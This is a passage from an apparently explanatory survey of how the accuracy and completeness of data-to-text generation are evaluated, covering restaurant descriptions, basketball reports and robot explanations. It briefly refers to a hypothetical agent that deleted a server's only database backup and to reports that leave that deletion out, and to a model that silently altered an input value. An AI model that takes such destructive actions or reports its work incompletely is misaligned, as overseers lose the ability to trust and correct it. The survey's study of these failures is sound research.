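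Most entrants instead trained a sequence-to-sequence system, a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns the record into lists of numbers. The decoder then writes the text one word at a time, giving every possible next word a probability based on the record and the words so far. After "Green Man serves", for example, "French" should be very likely. Many teams replaced venue names with placeholders during training and restored the real names afterwards, so the network could handle names it had never seen.

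Training raises the probability of the words that the human writers used. It doesn't force the network to mention each slot exactly once, and a text that stops early can still be probable. Most teams therefore added a check.

The most common check was reranking. TGen, the organisers' baseline system, generates several candidate texts, uses a second network to detect which slots each one expresses, and penalises those that don't match the record. For example, the most probable candidate for the Green Man might leave out "not family friendly" and have a log-probability of −2.1, while a complete candidate has −2.9. A penalty of 1 for each missing slot lowers the first score to −3.1, so TGen chooses the complete text. *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation* (2018) presents Slug, the competition's overall winner, which did much the same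 with a slot aligner, a set of heuristics that match words and phrases in the text to slots.

Reranking cannot help if every candidate omits the same slot. Constrained decoding acts earlier, by restricting what the decoder may write next. *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019) adds a plan of the sentence's structure to each record and uses that plan to restrict the decoder. The method in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) falls between reranking and constrained decoding. It tracks which slots the network has mentioned as it generates the candidates, so each finished candidate comes with an estimate of its errors.

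### Slot error rate and word overlap

The slot error rate counts three kinds of mistake:

slot error rate = (missed slots + added slots + slots with a wrong value) ÷ all slots in the input

If a text about the Green Man leaves out "not family friendly" and gets everything else right, its slot error rate is 1/6, or about 17%. The text can still be fluent, and a parent reading it has no reason to suspect something is missing. A text that calls the place family friendly also scores 1/6, though it is more likely to lead the parent to visit. Some versions of the measure also count repeated slots as errors.

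To compute the rate automatically, someone has to write patterns for the many ways of expressing each slot. Researchers often used word-overlap scores instead, which need only a human text for comparison. The best known, BLEU, calculates the share of single words in the generated text that also occur in a human text, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then lowers the score if the generated text is shorter than the human one.

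Suppose the human text is "Green Man serves French food near All Bar One in the city centre. It costs more than £30 and is not family friendly." The table gives the BLEU scores of three other texts scored against it, ignoring capital letters and counting each punctuation mark as a word.

| Generated text | Slot error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "In the city centre near All Bar One, Green Man offers French food for over £30. It is not suitable for families." | 0 | 0.26 |
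| "Green Man serves French food near All Bar One in the city centre. It costs more than £30." | 1/6 | 0.75 |
| "Green Man serves French food near All Bar One in the city centre. It costs more than £30 and is family friendly." | 1/6 | 0.89 |

The only correct text scores lowest because it uses different words from the human-written text, and the text with the false claim scores highest because the only difference is a missing "not". Comparing each text with several human-written ones, as the challenge did, reduces the penalty for rewording, but a missing "not" still lowers the score only slightly.

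Puzikov and Gurevych saw the same thing in practice. They also built a neural system, which had a BLEU score of 0.71 on the development records, against 0.69 for TGen and 0.61 for their templates. When they read 100 texts from each system, they found that the neural system had dropped content 49 times, TGen 9 times and the templates never. They entered the templates in the competition.

### What the raters preferred

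Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, ranked 20 of the entries and TGen on overall quality and on whether a native speaker could have written the text. In a separate task for each question, they had crowd workers compare five texts at a time for the same record, and showed the record only for the quality task. They also counted missed and added content, both by asking crowd workers and by running a pattern-matching script. The table shows five of the 21 systems, with the workers' figure before the script's.

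| System | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Texts that missed content | Texts that added content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug (trained, with slot aligner) | 1 | 2–3 | 18% / 8% | 9% / 5% |
| TUDA (Puzikov and Gurevych's templates) | 2–4 | 5–10 | 7% / 0% | 19% / 0% |
| TGen (trained, with reranking) | 3–6 | 4–8 | 24% / 18% | 8% / 5% |
| FORGe3 (templates taken from the training texts) | 15–16 | 20–21 | 30% / 58% | 11% / 3% |
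| Sheff2 (trained, no check) | 20–21 | 1 | 65% / 94% | 12% / 6% |

Sheff2 came first for naturalness and joint last for quality. Given a record for Clowns, a coffee shop near All Bar One with a rating of 3 out of 5, it wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." A native speaker could easily have written that, but it gets the type of venue wrong and omits the rating, which are two of the record's four slots. Raters who could not see the record could not have detected either error.

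A trained system won the quality ranking, and a set of templates that took a few hours came close behind, so the ranking doesn't show that either kind of system is better as such. Among the sequence-to-sequence entries, those in the bottom two quality groups had no reranking step for coverage, while all the higher ones had an explicit check. This pattern fits the counts of missed content, though Dušek and colleagues point out that the entries differed in several ways at once, so the competition was not a controlled test of coverage checks.

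Templates alone do not prevent omissions. FORGe3 used sentence patterns extracted automatically from the crowd workers' texts, and it omitted content more often than TGen did. The trained systems made errors without necessarily offering more variety. Excluding restaurant names, Slug used 74 different words and punctuation marks in the whole test and TUDA used 57, whereas a set of human texts, one per record, used 542.

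Neither set of error counts is fully reliable. The workers reported added content in 19% of TUDA's texts, but the script found none, and Puzikov and Gurevych found no content errors in the 100 texts they read. The organisers later judged that the workers had overestimated errors. But the script probably favoured TUDA, because its patterns could easily recognise TUDA's few fixed phrases. The two methods still broadly agree on the order of most systems, and both found omissions more common than additions. The word-overlap scores were much less useful, since their correlations with the human judgements were all below 0.2.

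Human ratings can miss errors too. *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text* (Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues, 2021) compared template, neural and human-written descriptions of people on Wikipedia. It found no significant link between dropped or invented facts in the neural texts and low ratings. One neural text described a footballer's debut in a "2-2 win over Manchester City", an impossible result, yet it averaged 3.7 out of 5 for quality. The study used only 69 neural texts and 29 respondents, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

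### How training texts teach omission

The organisers asked crowd workers to express every slot but did not penalise them for skipping one. Dušek and colleagues checked 50 texts by hand and found that 11 omitted something from the record and 9 added something. Many of these differences were minor, such as adding or omitting the word "restaurant". But a network trained on such pairs also learns to treat omissions as acceptable.

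Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, measured how much mismatches between records and texts mattered. Correcting tens of thousands of texts would have taken a lot of work, so they changed the records instead. For example, one record placed the coffee shop Cotto by the riverside and gave its price, but the worker's text placed it in the city centre and omitted the price. Their script changed the area to "city centre" and deleted the price slot. The text then matched its record, so it no longer trained the network to omit prices. By the script's count, the original training texts had a slot error rate of 17.69%.

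They then trained one version of TGen on the original data and another on the cleaned data, and tested both on the original test records. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, and all other figures are percentages of slots.

| Training data | Reranking | Missed | Added | Wrong | Slot error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 15.77 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 15.94 | 63.37 |
| Original | yes | 4.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 4.27 | 66.41 |
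| Cleaned | no | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 65.87 |
| Cleaned | yes | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 66.24 |

Cleaning the data helped more than reranking did. With both, the slot error rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, while BLEU fell slightly. The test records had nearly seven slots each, so a rate of 4.27% means roughly three errors in every ten texts. Checking by hand, the researchers found 22 missed slots in 100 texts from the system trained on the original data and none in 100 texts from the system trained on the cleaned data. This manual check matters because the same script had both cleaned the training data and scored the results.

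Most of the benefit came from correcting the records whose texts left something out. With reranking, correcting only those records gave an error rate of 0.53%, compared with 3.09% when the researchers corrected only the records whose texts added something.

The cleaned data also contained many more distinct records, which may explain part of the improvement. The gain was smaller on a cleaned and more difficult test set, from 4.05% to 0.87%. Another type of network, SC-LSTM, improved only from 31.51% to 29.37% on the original test, so clean data cannot fix a generator that handles its input badly. But most of TGen's omissions seem to have come from imitating people who left things out. BT-45's omissions came instead from rules that gave some events low importance.

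### Checking in both directions

The pattern-matching script worked because restaurant records have only eight kinds of slot. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) presents a checker designed to need less work for each new subject. It uses an existing neural network for textual entailment, which means that one text follows from another. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the network estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

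In their example, the record states that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." Simple templates first turn the two facts into sentences, and the checker then works in both directions:

1. To look for omissions, it takes the generated text as the premise and tests each fact separately. The probability of entailment is 0.97 for the location but only 0.04 for "Blue Spice is a pub", so the checker reports the pub as missing.
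2. To look for unsupported claims, it takes the two facts together as the premise and tests the whole text. The probability is 0.11, because neither fact mentions children, so the checker reports a hallucination.

The omission test identifies the missing fact, but the test for unsupported claims gives only one verdict on the whole text. Finding the unsupported words requires fact-checking each claim.

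The checker and the hand-written script agreed on whether a text was correct for 93.3% of the challenge systems' texts. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements and thought the checker was right in 45 of them. On TGen texts that experts had labelled, the checker was correct 97.8% of the time and the script 99.5%. The checker did much worse on human-written descriptions, at 70.0%, because people vary their wording more than generators do. It also had trouble with texts that interpreted a value, such as "cheap" for a price of less than £20 or "adult-only" for a venue that was not family friendly. Whether these are errors is partly a matter of opinion.

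A bigger limitation is that the omission test, like van Deemter's scheme, suits only tasks in which the text must express the whole input. When a generator selects its content, Dušek and Kasner advise testing only for unsupported claims, unless the generator also outputs a list of the facts it selected. Even with that list, the test would show only whether the text matches the selection, not whether the selection was good.

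### Larger models and surprising inputs

The networks in the challenge learned only from restaurant texts. Today's language models train on a large part of the internet before they process a record, which improves their command of language but also biases them toward what such a record usually contains.

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, studied whether larger models make fewer factual errors. They trained 19 models from three families, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, on five datasets that included the E2E texts. The models ranged from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Four automatic metrics scored how consistent each text was with its input, and the researchers fitted two kinds of curve to the errors. The one that usually fitted better was

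inconsistency = C·e^(βx) + D

where x is the model's size and β is negative. The title may suggest that errors explode as models grow, but the curve describes a rapid fall towards a floor, D. The fitted values of β mostly lay between −1.8 and −0.6. If x is in billions of parameters and β is −1, about 95% of the error above the floor has gone by 3 billion parameters, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. In the study, the gains levelled off at roughly 3 to 4 billion.

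On the E2E data and a similar set about video games, however, larger models sometimes made more errors when they always chose highly probable words instead of sampling at random. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that this way of choosing words may reinforce errors in the training texts, or that large models may fit such narrow subjects too closely, but they tested neither explanation. The first would be consistent with the finding that TGen learned to omit facts from its training examples.

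The choice of models limits how far these curves apply to current systems. All three families date from 2022 or 2023, and the largest model is about a tenth the size of the bigger open models now in use. The researchers adapted each model with a small amount of extra training and never tested the now common method of instructing a model to describe the data. The BLOOM family had only five models, and its results often failed the statistical test of whether the curve fitted. No person checked the texts, and the metrics mainly test whether the input supports the claims in a text, so a text that dropped "not family friendly" could still score well.

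A newer study by Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), used much more recent models and included omissions in its scores. It tested whether models describe data less faithfully when the data conflicts with what they learned in training. The researchers started with 1,023 small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. For 912 of these, they made a counterfactual version by swapping in other real names, dates or places, and a fictional version with invented ones. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, then described every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness.

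| Size of model | True facts | Fictional facts | Counterfactual facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

On average, counterfactual facts lowered the score by only 0.049. Language mattered far more, at least for the small models, whose scores averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian. The large models rarely made any kind of error. By Kimi's count, they left out a fact in at most 0.5% of their texts.

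Even the small penalty may not be real. When DeepSeek V4 Pro did the scoring, the penalty was 0.177, more than three times as large, but DeepSeek's scores agreed much less with human scores on a fresh sample. Kimi scored texts about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but texts about counterfactual facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point bias is several times the small penalty. An automatic judge that scores texts about surprising data less generously can therefore make a generator seem to resist such data.

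The models also often failed to notice that the facts were false. Kochelka and colleagues asked each model to classify the inputs as true, fictional or counterfactual, and the best was right only 54.2% of the time, against about 33% for guessing. The facts were local and obscure, which made it unlikely that the models had memorised the test but also meant that many of the false facts would not have seemed surprising. The researchers therefore also grouped the scores by how each model had classified the input. Large models scored almost the same in every group. Small models averaged 3.88 on inputs they classed as true and 3.44 on those they classed as counterfactual, while medium models did slightly better on inputs they classed as counterfactual. The results don't rule out a stronger effect for well-known facts or for models that reason at length before answering, since the study used obscure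 facts and turned reasoning off or kept it low.

A few individual errors were clearer. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote the real date, 1620, which was unfaithful to the input and broke the instruction to keep every value exactly. An overseer would find such a mistake hard to spot, because it replaces a strange value, perhaps the one she needed to see, with one she would expect. The researchers also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to treat every fact as authoritative and correct nothing, but it changed the average score by only −0.012.

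## Basketball reports: checking every claim in a long text

A restaurant record has at most eight slots, and a complete description covers them all. The statistics for one professional basketball game fill about 628 records, each with three parts, such as Russell Westbrook, points and 50. That is too many for a readable report to cover. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, paired about 4,900 tables of these records with game reports that professional writers had produced for fantasy basketball fans. They called the collection RotoWire, and its reports average 337 words. The task is to write a similar report from the table alone.

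Basketball reports are harder to check than restaurant descriptions because the writer chooses which facts to include. The slot error rate needs a list of what the text must express, and no such list exists here. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (2023), Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan point out that a writer can tell the story of a game correctly in many ways. Some claims also require calculation. The table gives points by quarter, so a half-time score requires adding two numbers for each team, and a "double-double" requires establishing that a player reached ten in exactly two of five statistics (points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks). Sentences in a long text also depend on each other. After a sentence about one team's best player, readers will assume that the next player mentioned belongs to the same team.

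### Early systems and the extraction metric

Wiseman and colleagues compared a template program with several neural networks. The template program wrote one sentence about the result, one about each of the six top scorers, and a closing sentence about the teams' next games. The networks had an encoder and a decoder, like those in the restaurant challenge. In most of them, the decoder could either output a word from its vocabulary or copy a value from the table at each step.

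The researchers scored the reports by training another network to extract table entries from text. This extractor pairs each name in a sentence with each number in the same sentence, and predicts what the number measures or that the two are unrelated. For example, it should extract the relation (Miami Heat, 95, points) from a sentence saying that the Atlanta Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103–95. A program then looks up each relation in the table. The report's precision is the share of relations found there. The researchers measured content selection by comparing the report's relations with those extracted from the human report on the same game.

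| System | Relations found in the table | Relations extracted per report | Share of the human report's relations covered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.3% | 49.6 | 64.7% | 6.8 |
| Best copying network | 71.8% | 12.8 | 27.2% | 14.5 |

The network scored better on BLEU because it had learned the style of the human reports, but one of its texts had the Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets, 49–49. The exact scores deserve some caution because Ratish Puduppully, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata later found a bug in the code that computed them (*Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, 2018).

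The template's 99.3% precision is also misleading. Its closing sentence always said that one team would next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other would travel to play the Bulls, whichever teams had just met. Nearly every report must therefore have ended with a false claim. Thomson and colleagues explain that extractors like the one used in this metric are trained only on facts present in the data. The table contains no future fixtures, so the extractor never learned to recognise claims about them.

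### PARENT

The metric PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) doesn't need an extractor. It compares the words of a generated text with both the table and a human text. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues designed it because human texts often contain facts that the table lacks (*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, 2019). They found such facts in 62% of the short Wikipedia biographies they studied. BLEU penalises a system for leaving these facts out, and for adding true facts from the table that the human writer didn't use.

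In one of their examples, the human-written text calls Michael Dahlquist a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The table gives his birthplace as Seattle, Washington, but doesn't mention a band.

| How the generated text describes him | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

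To compute precision, PARENT takes every sequence g of one to four words in the generated text. The sequence earns 1 if it also occurs in the human text. Otherwise, in the simpler version of the metric, it earns

w(g) = words of g that occur in the table ÷ words in g

"Washington" earns 1, "from Seattle" earns 1/2 because "from" is not in the table, and "Grateful Dead" earns 0. PARENT averages the rewards for each length and takes the geometric mean of the four averages. Recall has two parts, one against the human text (R_h) and one against the table (R_t):

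recall = R_h^(1−λ) × R_t^λ

The weight λ sets how much the table counts. R_h also weights each sequence from the human text by w(g), so a system isn't penalized for omitting Silkworm. The final score combines precision and recall as F1 does.

When Dhingra and colleagues compared systems that wrote biographies, PARENT's average correlation with human judgments was 0.84, against 0.48 for BLEU and 0.76 for the best metric based on extraction. PARENT did much worse on individual texts. Given two texts for the same table, it matched the human preference only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

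The PARENT paper did not test the metric on basketball reports, and its formulas suggest that it would miss common errors there. If a report credited Isaiah Thomas with Marc Gasol's 18 points, every name and number in the sentence would still occur somewhere in the table, so w(g) would not fall. R_t also treats a value as mentioned if it appears anywhere in the report, so a single "5" would count as a mention for every player who had five rebounds or five assists.

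### Marking errors by hand

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people check every claim instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Candidates mark the errors in a text whose errors the researchers already know. Only those who find at least 70% can continue. Of 18 crowd workers who tried, 10 made no effort and four passed, three of whom took the job.
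2. Three annotators work through each report separately, with access to a public basketball database. They mark every error and, where possible, give a correction.
3. They put each error in one of six categories: number, name (including teams, places and weekdays), word (any other wrong word), context (a phrase that leads readers to a false inference), not checkable, and other.
4. A researcher combines the three sets of marks and keeps the errors that at least two annotators found.

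Each annotator needs 20 to 30 minutes per report, and the total cost is about $30 per report. Thomson and Reiter illustrate the method with a short text about a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns, which they assembled from the output of several systems and edited slightly. The text contains 12 errors, and the table shows nine of them.

| What the text states | Errors | What the annotation notes |
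|---|---|---|
| The game was on Monday | 1 name | It was on Wednesday |
| The Grizzlies outscored the Suns 59–42 in the first half | 1 word, 2 numbers | The Suns led 52–46 |
| Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points | 1 word | Mike Conley had 24 |
| Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points | 1 context | He did score 15, but for the Suns |
| Thomas averages 19 points for the season so far | 1 not checkable | Sources don't give averages up to that date |
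| The Suns play next on the road against the Boston Celtics | 1 word, 1 name | They play at home against the Sacramento Kings |

The false half-time score counts as three errors, so the total depends on the counting rules. Suppose a report states that Lou Williams had 30 points and six rebounds, but he had 14 points and one rebound, and Solomon Hill had 30 and six. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Annotators must choose the option with fewer errors, although that can be hard to work out in a badly garbled sentence.

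Thomson and Reiter count a claim as an error if it is false in the real world, even if it agrees with the data, and accept a true claim even if the data don't support it. A system that names the next opponent by luck makes no error under this rule. They argue that readers want the truth about the game, and that good reports include sensible inferences, such as that the Grizzlies' home games take place in Memphis. The rule is a weakness for an overseer because it accepts lucky guesses, and a generator that makes unsupported claims will be wrong another time. The method also relies on a public record of what happened, which exists for a basketball game but not for the contents of an activation.

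The error lists are reliable. Thomson and colleagues had the three original annotators and a fourth worker re-examine every listed error on which the three had not fully agreed. About 98% of the listed errors were either undisputed or confirmed on re-examination.

### Invented fixtures and misleading truths

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, applied the method to 20 reports from each of three neural systems. The first was the copying network of Wiseman and colleagues. The second, by Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, first plans which records to mention. The third, by Clément Rebuffel and colleagues, groups the statistics by player and team before writing. The table gives the average number of errors per report.

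| Category | Copying | Planning | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Name | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Word | 6.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Context | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Not checkable | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Other | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 24.3 | 19.3 | 17.5 |

These networks date from 2017 to 2020 and learned mainly from the RotoWire reports, so their error totals do not describe current language models. Those totals were far too high for use even at the time. Thomson and Reiter thought published sports stories should average fewer than one error each, and preferably 0.1, while medical reports that support clinical decisions would probably need fewer than 0.001.

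Thomson and colleagues also checked 40 reports by human writers and found an average of 1.6 errors per report, plus 3.25 claims that the annotators could not check. One writer had reported 34 minutes of play as 43. The researchers had planted 355 simple errors in these reports to keep the annotators alert, and the final list included 94% of them, so the low error count is probably not due to careless checking.

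Many of the name errors came from sentences about the next game. Human reports often end with each team's next opponent, and the networks learned to end the same way. But their input contained no fixtures, so they filled in a team and a weekday, usually wrongly, and name errors rose sharply at the end of the reports. The networks learned to invent facts because they imitated journalists who knew more than the table contained, just as the restaurant generators had learned to omit facts by imitating crowd workers who left things out. Better copying cannot fix this because the input has no fixture to copy, so the generator has to leave the sentence out.

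Context errors were much rarer, but they are harder for a reader to catch. The word "added" wrongly implies that Isaiah Thomas scored his 15 points for the Grizzlies, but anyone who looks him up will find that he did score 15 points, which seems to confirm the sentence. Nearly all the context errors came from mentioning a player where readers would assume the wrong team or role. The system that grouped statistics by player made the fewest errors with numbers but the most context errors. Thomson and Reiter suggest that it may have become better at giving players the right statistics but worse at putting the players in a sensible order, though they did not test this.

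### Programs that find the errors

Thomson and Reiter then organised a competition to find cheaper ways of detecting errors. Teams received the 60 annotated reports for training and had to find the 622 errors in 30 new ones. Reiter and Thomson (2020) explain the scoring in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy* using a text with errors in a team name, a weekday and the phrase "game-high". A program that marks all three errors, but also the correct name Jamal Murray, has a recall of 3/3 and a precision of 3/4. A mark counts as a match if it overlaps a real error, even if the program chose the wrong category.

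| Entry | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and one annotator | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Laval University, program only | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Eurecom | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The best fully automatic entry did much better than the extraction metric. When Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version of that metric on 21 earlier reports, it found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, and it could not detect any other kind. This explains how the planning and grouping systems could score above 0.87 on extraction precision while making nearly 20 errors per report.

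Laval's program highlighted suspicious words, and one person then decided which were wrong. This was much quicker than the full method and about as thorough as a single annotator working without help. The three original annotators each found between 82% and 87% of the listed errors, although this comparison favors them because they helped make the list.

No automatic entry found any context errors, and the best found about half of the word errors. All of them missed the same 84 errors. Of these, 27 were simple mistakes, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 were false comparisons, such as saying that a team outscored its opponents "28-28". Fourteen involved claims that someone was the "only other" player to reach ten points. To check such a claim, a program must find every player on the team who reached ten points and confirm that the report has already mentioned the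 rest. The other errors required data from outside the game or misdescribed a group of players. Wrong numbers made up 8% of the 84, compared with 33% of all the errors. As generators get better at copying numbers, a growing share of the remaining errors may be ones that these programs cannot detect.

### Rules that supply facts to a trained checker

The best automatic entry, *Text-in-Context* (Kasner, Mille and Dušek, 2021), combined the two families of generator, using hand-written rules to state the facts and a trained network to compare them with the report. The rules turn every entry in the table into a sentence and also state 85 kinds of fact that follow from the table, such as who won the first half or who had a double-double. The submitted version produced about 112 sentences per game.

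The checking network can read only about a tenth of this text at once, so for each sentence in the report, another network selects the 40 fact sentences closest to it in meaning. The checker reads these alongside that sentence and labels each word in it as correct or as one of the error types. In one example, a report credits DeMarre Carroll with 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and one steal. According to the selected facts, Patrick Patterson had 14 points, five rebounds, one assist and no steals, and Carroll did not play. The checker marks Carroll's name and the number of steals as errors.

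To get more training data, Kasner and colleagues created artificial errors by swapping names and changing numbers in human-written reports. In development tests, a checker trained only on these errors found at most about a third of the real errors, while the submitted version, which was also trained on the annotated reports, found 61%.

A person can read the facts behind any of the checker's decisions, which is an advantage over a network that works from the table directly. But the checker's rules derive 85 kinds of fact, which the researchers chose by reading 20 human reports, so a less common claim may have no fact to match it. The checker also processes one sentence at a time, so it cannot detect that "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is misleading after a sentence about the other team.

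### Language models as annotators

A general language model can do the same job from written instructions. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with screened crowd workers on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Language models had written these texts, which averaged 118 words, from newly downloaded data. The annotators marked contradictions, claims they could not check, and vaguer faults such as misleading or incoherent passages.

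In most cases, three of the models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) agreed with the crowd workers at least as well as two human annotators agreed with each other. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini.

The agreement was weaker than it sounds. The researchers examined 216 of the models' marks, from this task and another on propaganda, and judged 49.5% fully correct, while they judged 45.3% of a sample of the crowd workers' marks correct. These samples deliberately covered every category, so they may overstate how often the annotators were wrong in ordinary use. Some of the models' mistakes were matters of taste, such as marking a rounded number as misleading. Others were misreadings, such as a claim that the data contained no wind speeds when they did. Occasionally a model marked a passage as an error but described it as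 correct in the explanation.

All six models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. The lesson about human annotators will stay relevant longer. Matching one crowd worker is a low standard if that worker is wrong half the time, but errors that two or three careful annotators marked independently were almost always real.

### Accurate reports can still leave things out

Thomson and Reiter's method does not count omissions, because annotators mark wrong words and a missing fact has no words to mark. Thomson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that every short report has to omit something, so content selection is a separate question from accuracy.

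The separation is sensible, but a report with no errors is accurate, not necessarily faithful. "The Grizzlies beat the Suns 102–91" would get a perfect score. Developers could also reduce a system's errors by making it drop every sentence about half-time scores and double-doubles, or by making its reports shorter. In the server example, annotators would find nothing wrong with report C, which left out the deleted backup, but they could mark "a backup" in report D as a context error. So the method catches an omission only if it makes a phrase in the text misleading.

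The content selection score comes closer to measuring omissions, since it measures the share of the human writer's facts that a report includes. The early template included 64.7% of them, and the best copying network included 27.2%. But the template achieved this by listing so many statistics that only 18.5% of the relations in its reports were ones the human writer had chosen. Using this score also means treating one writer's choices as the facts every reader needs, whatever their task.

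People find it hard to mark omissions consistently, even in translation, where they know the text should carry over everything in the original. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared how human annotators and four language models marked translation errors. People agreed with each other about where the errors were significantly more than the models agreed with people. For missing content, agreement was low for both people and models.

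## Explaining why a robot or software agent acted

A basketball table records what happened in a game, so an annotator can check most claims in a report against it. Someone who oversees a robot or a software agent usually also wants to know why it acted. In the server example, the log shows that the agent deleted the only backup of the customer database, but not why. An annotator therefore can't use the log to check an explanation such as "The agent deleted the backup because it was the largest file on the disk."

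Such a claim still has testable consequences. If the file's size was the reason, the agent should have left a much smaller backup alone. An engineer could shrink the file, run the agent again on a copy of the server and see what it does. Researchers have produced reports on agents' actions in four main ways but have seldom tested the reports like this.

| Kind of report | Input | How the text comes about | What researchers measured |
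|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based account | A route plan, or the situations in which a robot takes an action | Rules choose the facts and fill in templates | Length of the texts; demonstrations on several kinds of robot controller |
| Learned rationale | A game board and the latest move | A network imitates players' spoken explanations | Ratings and preferences |
| Decision-tree prompting | A path through a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour | A language model puts the path into words | Unsupported claims, helpfulness, predictions of the agent's actions |
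| Written reasoning | The task itself | The model writes it while working on the task | Whether the text mentions a hint that changed the answer |

### Narrating a robot's route

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, describe a template pipeline for a service robot that accompanies visitors and carries objects between offices. The people around the robot want different things from a report. A researcher may want every step of the route, while someone who walked beside the robot may only want to know how far they went. The program therefore has three settings:

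- **Abstraction** sets the vocabulary. The four levels use map coordinates, then angles, distances and times, then left and right turns, and finally named rooms and corridors.
- **Locality** sets which part of the route the text covers: all of it, one building or floor, or the area around one landmark.
- **Specificity** sets the amount of detail, from one statement about the whole route to one for every stretch of it.

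The program labels the points on the route, keeps only the chosen part, divides it into segments and fills in a template for each segment. On one trip, the robot went from a third-floor office to a seventh-floor office. At the most detailed setting with named places, the report has seven parts, covering the starting office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge, a kitchen, a second corridor and the destination. For a companion interested only in distance and time on the seventh floor, the whole report is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

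BT-45 used rules to predict which events would matter to a doctor or nurse. Here the reader does part of the content selection, so she knows what she has excluded. If she asks about the seventh floor, she won't conclude from the answer that nothing happened on the third.

However, the settings can't add facts that have no template. One of the paper's example readers is an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. The templates cover places, distances and times, so a text could show that one stretch took four minutes but not that a crowd had blocked the corridor. The program also works from the route plan and does not distinguish a planned trip from a completed one. If the plan went past the kitchen, the text could include "I passed the kitchen" even if the robot had turned back before getting there.

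Rosenthal and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of settings on plans for 24 random routes and counted the words and numbers in the texts. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words depending on the vocabulary, and the most general ones between 10 and 18. The counts show that the settings change the text as intended, but they don't measure whether anyone understood the robot better.

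*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a later system that uses a language model to narrate a robot's observations, internal status and plans. The system has three modes. Debug mode includes every detail with its numerical value, info mode gives a short summary without numbers, and alert mode covers only what requires the user's attention. The system also keeps a history of its narration to avoid repeating itself. In alert mode, the generator again selects the content, which carries the same risk as BT-45's handling of artefacts. If the text doesn't mention a problem, the user can't tell whether there was none or the system left it out as unimportant.

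### Stating a policy as a logical condition

A route narration covers one trip, but an overseer may want to know the general rule behind an action. That requires describing the robot's policy, the rule or program that determines what it does in each situation. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that produces such descriptions and answers questions about them. The system finds the situations in which the robot takes an action, simplifies them to a logical condition, and puts the condition into words with a template.

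Suppose a delivery robot's situation consists of three yes-or-no conditions: its battery is low (B), it is carrying a parcel (P), and the charger is free (F). The robot drives to the charger in three of the eight possible combinations.

| Battery low | Carrying a parcel | Charger free |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes |

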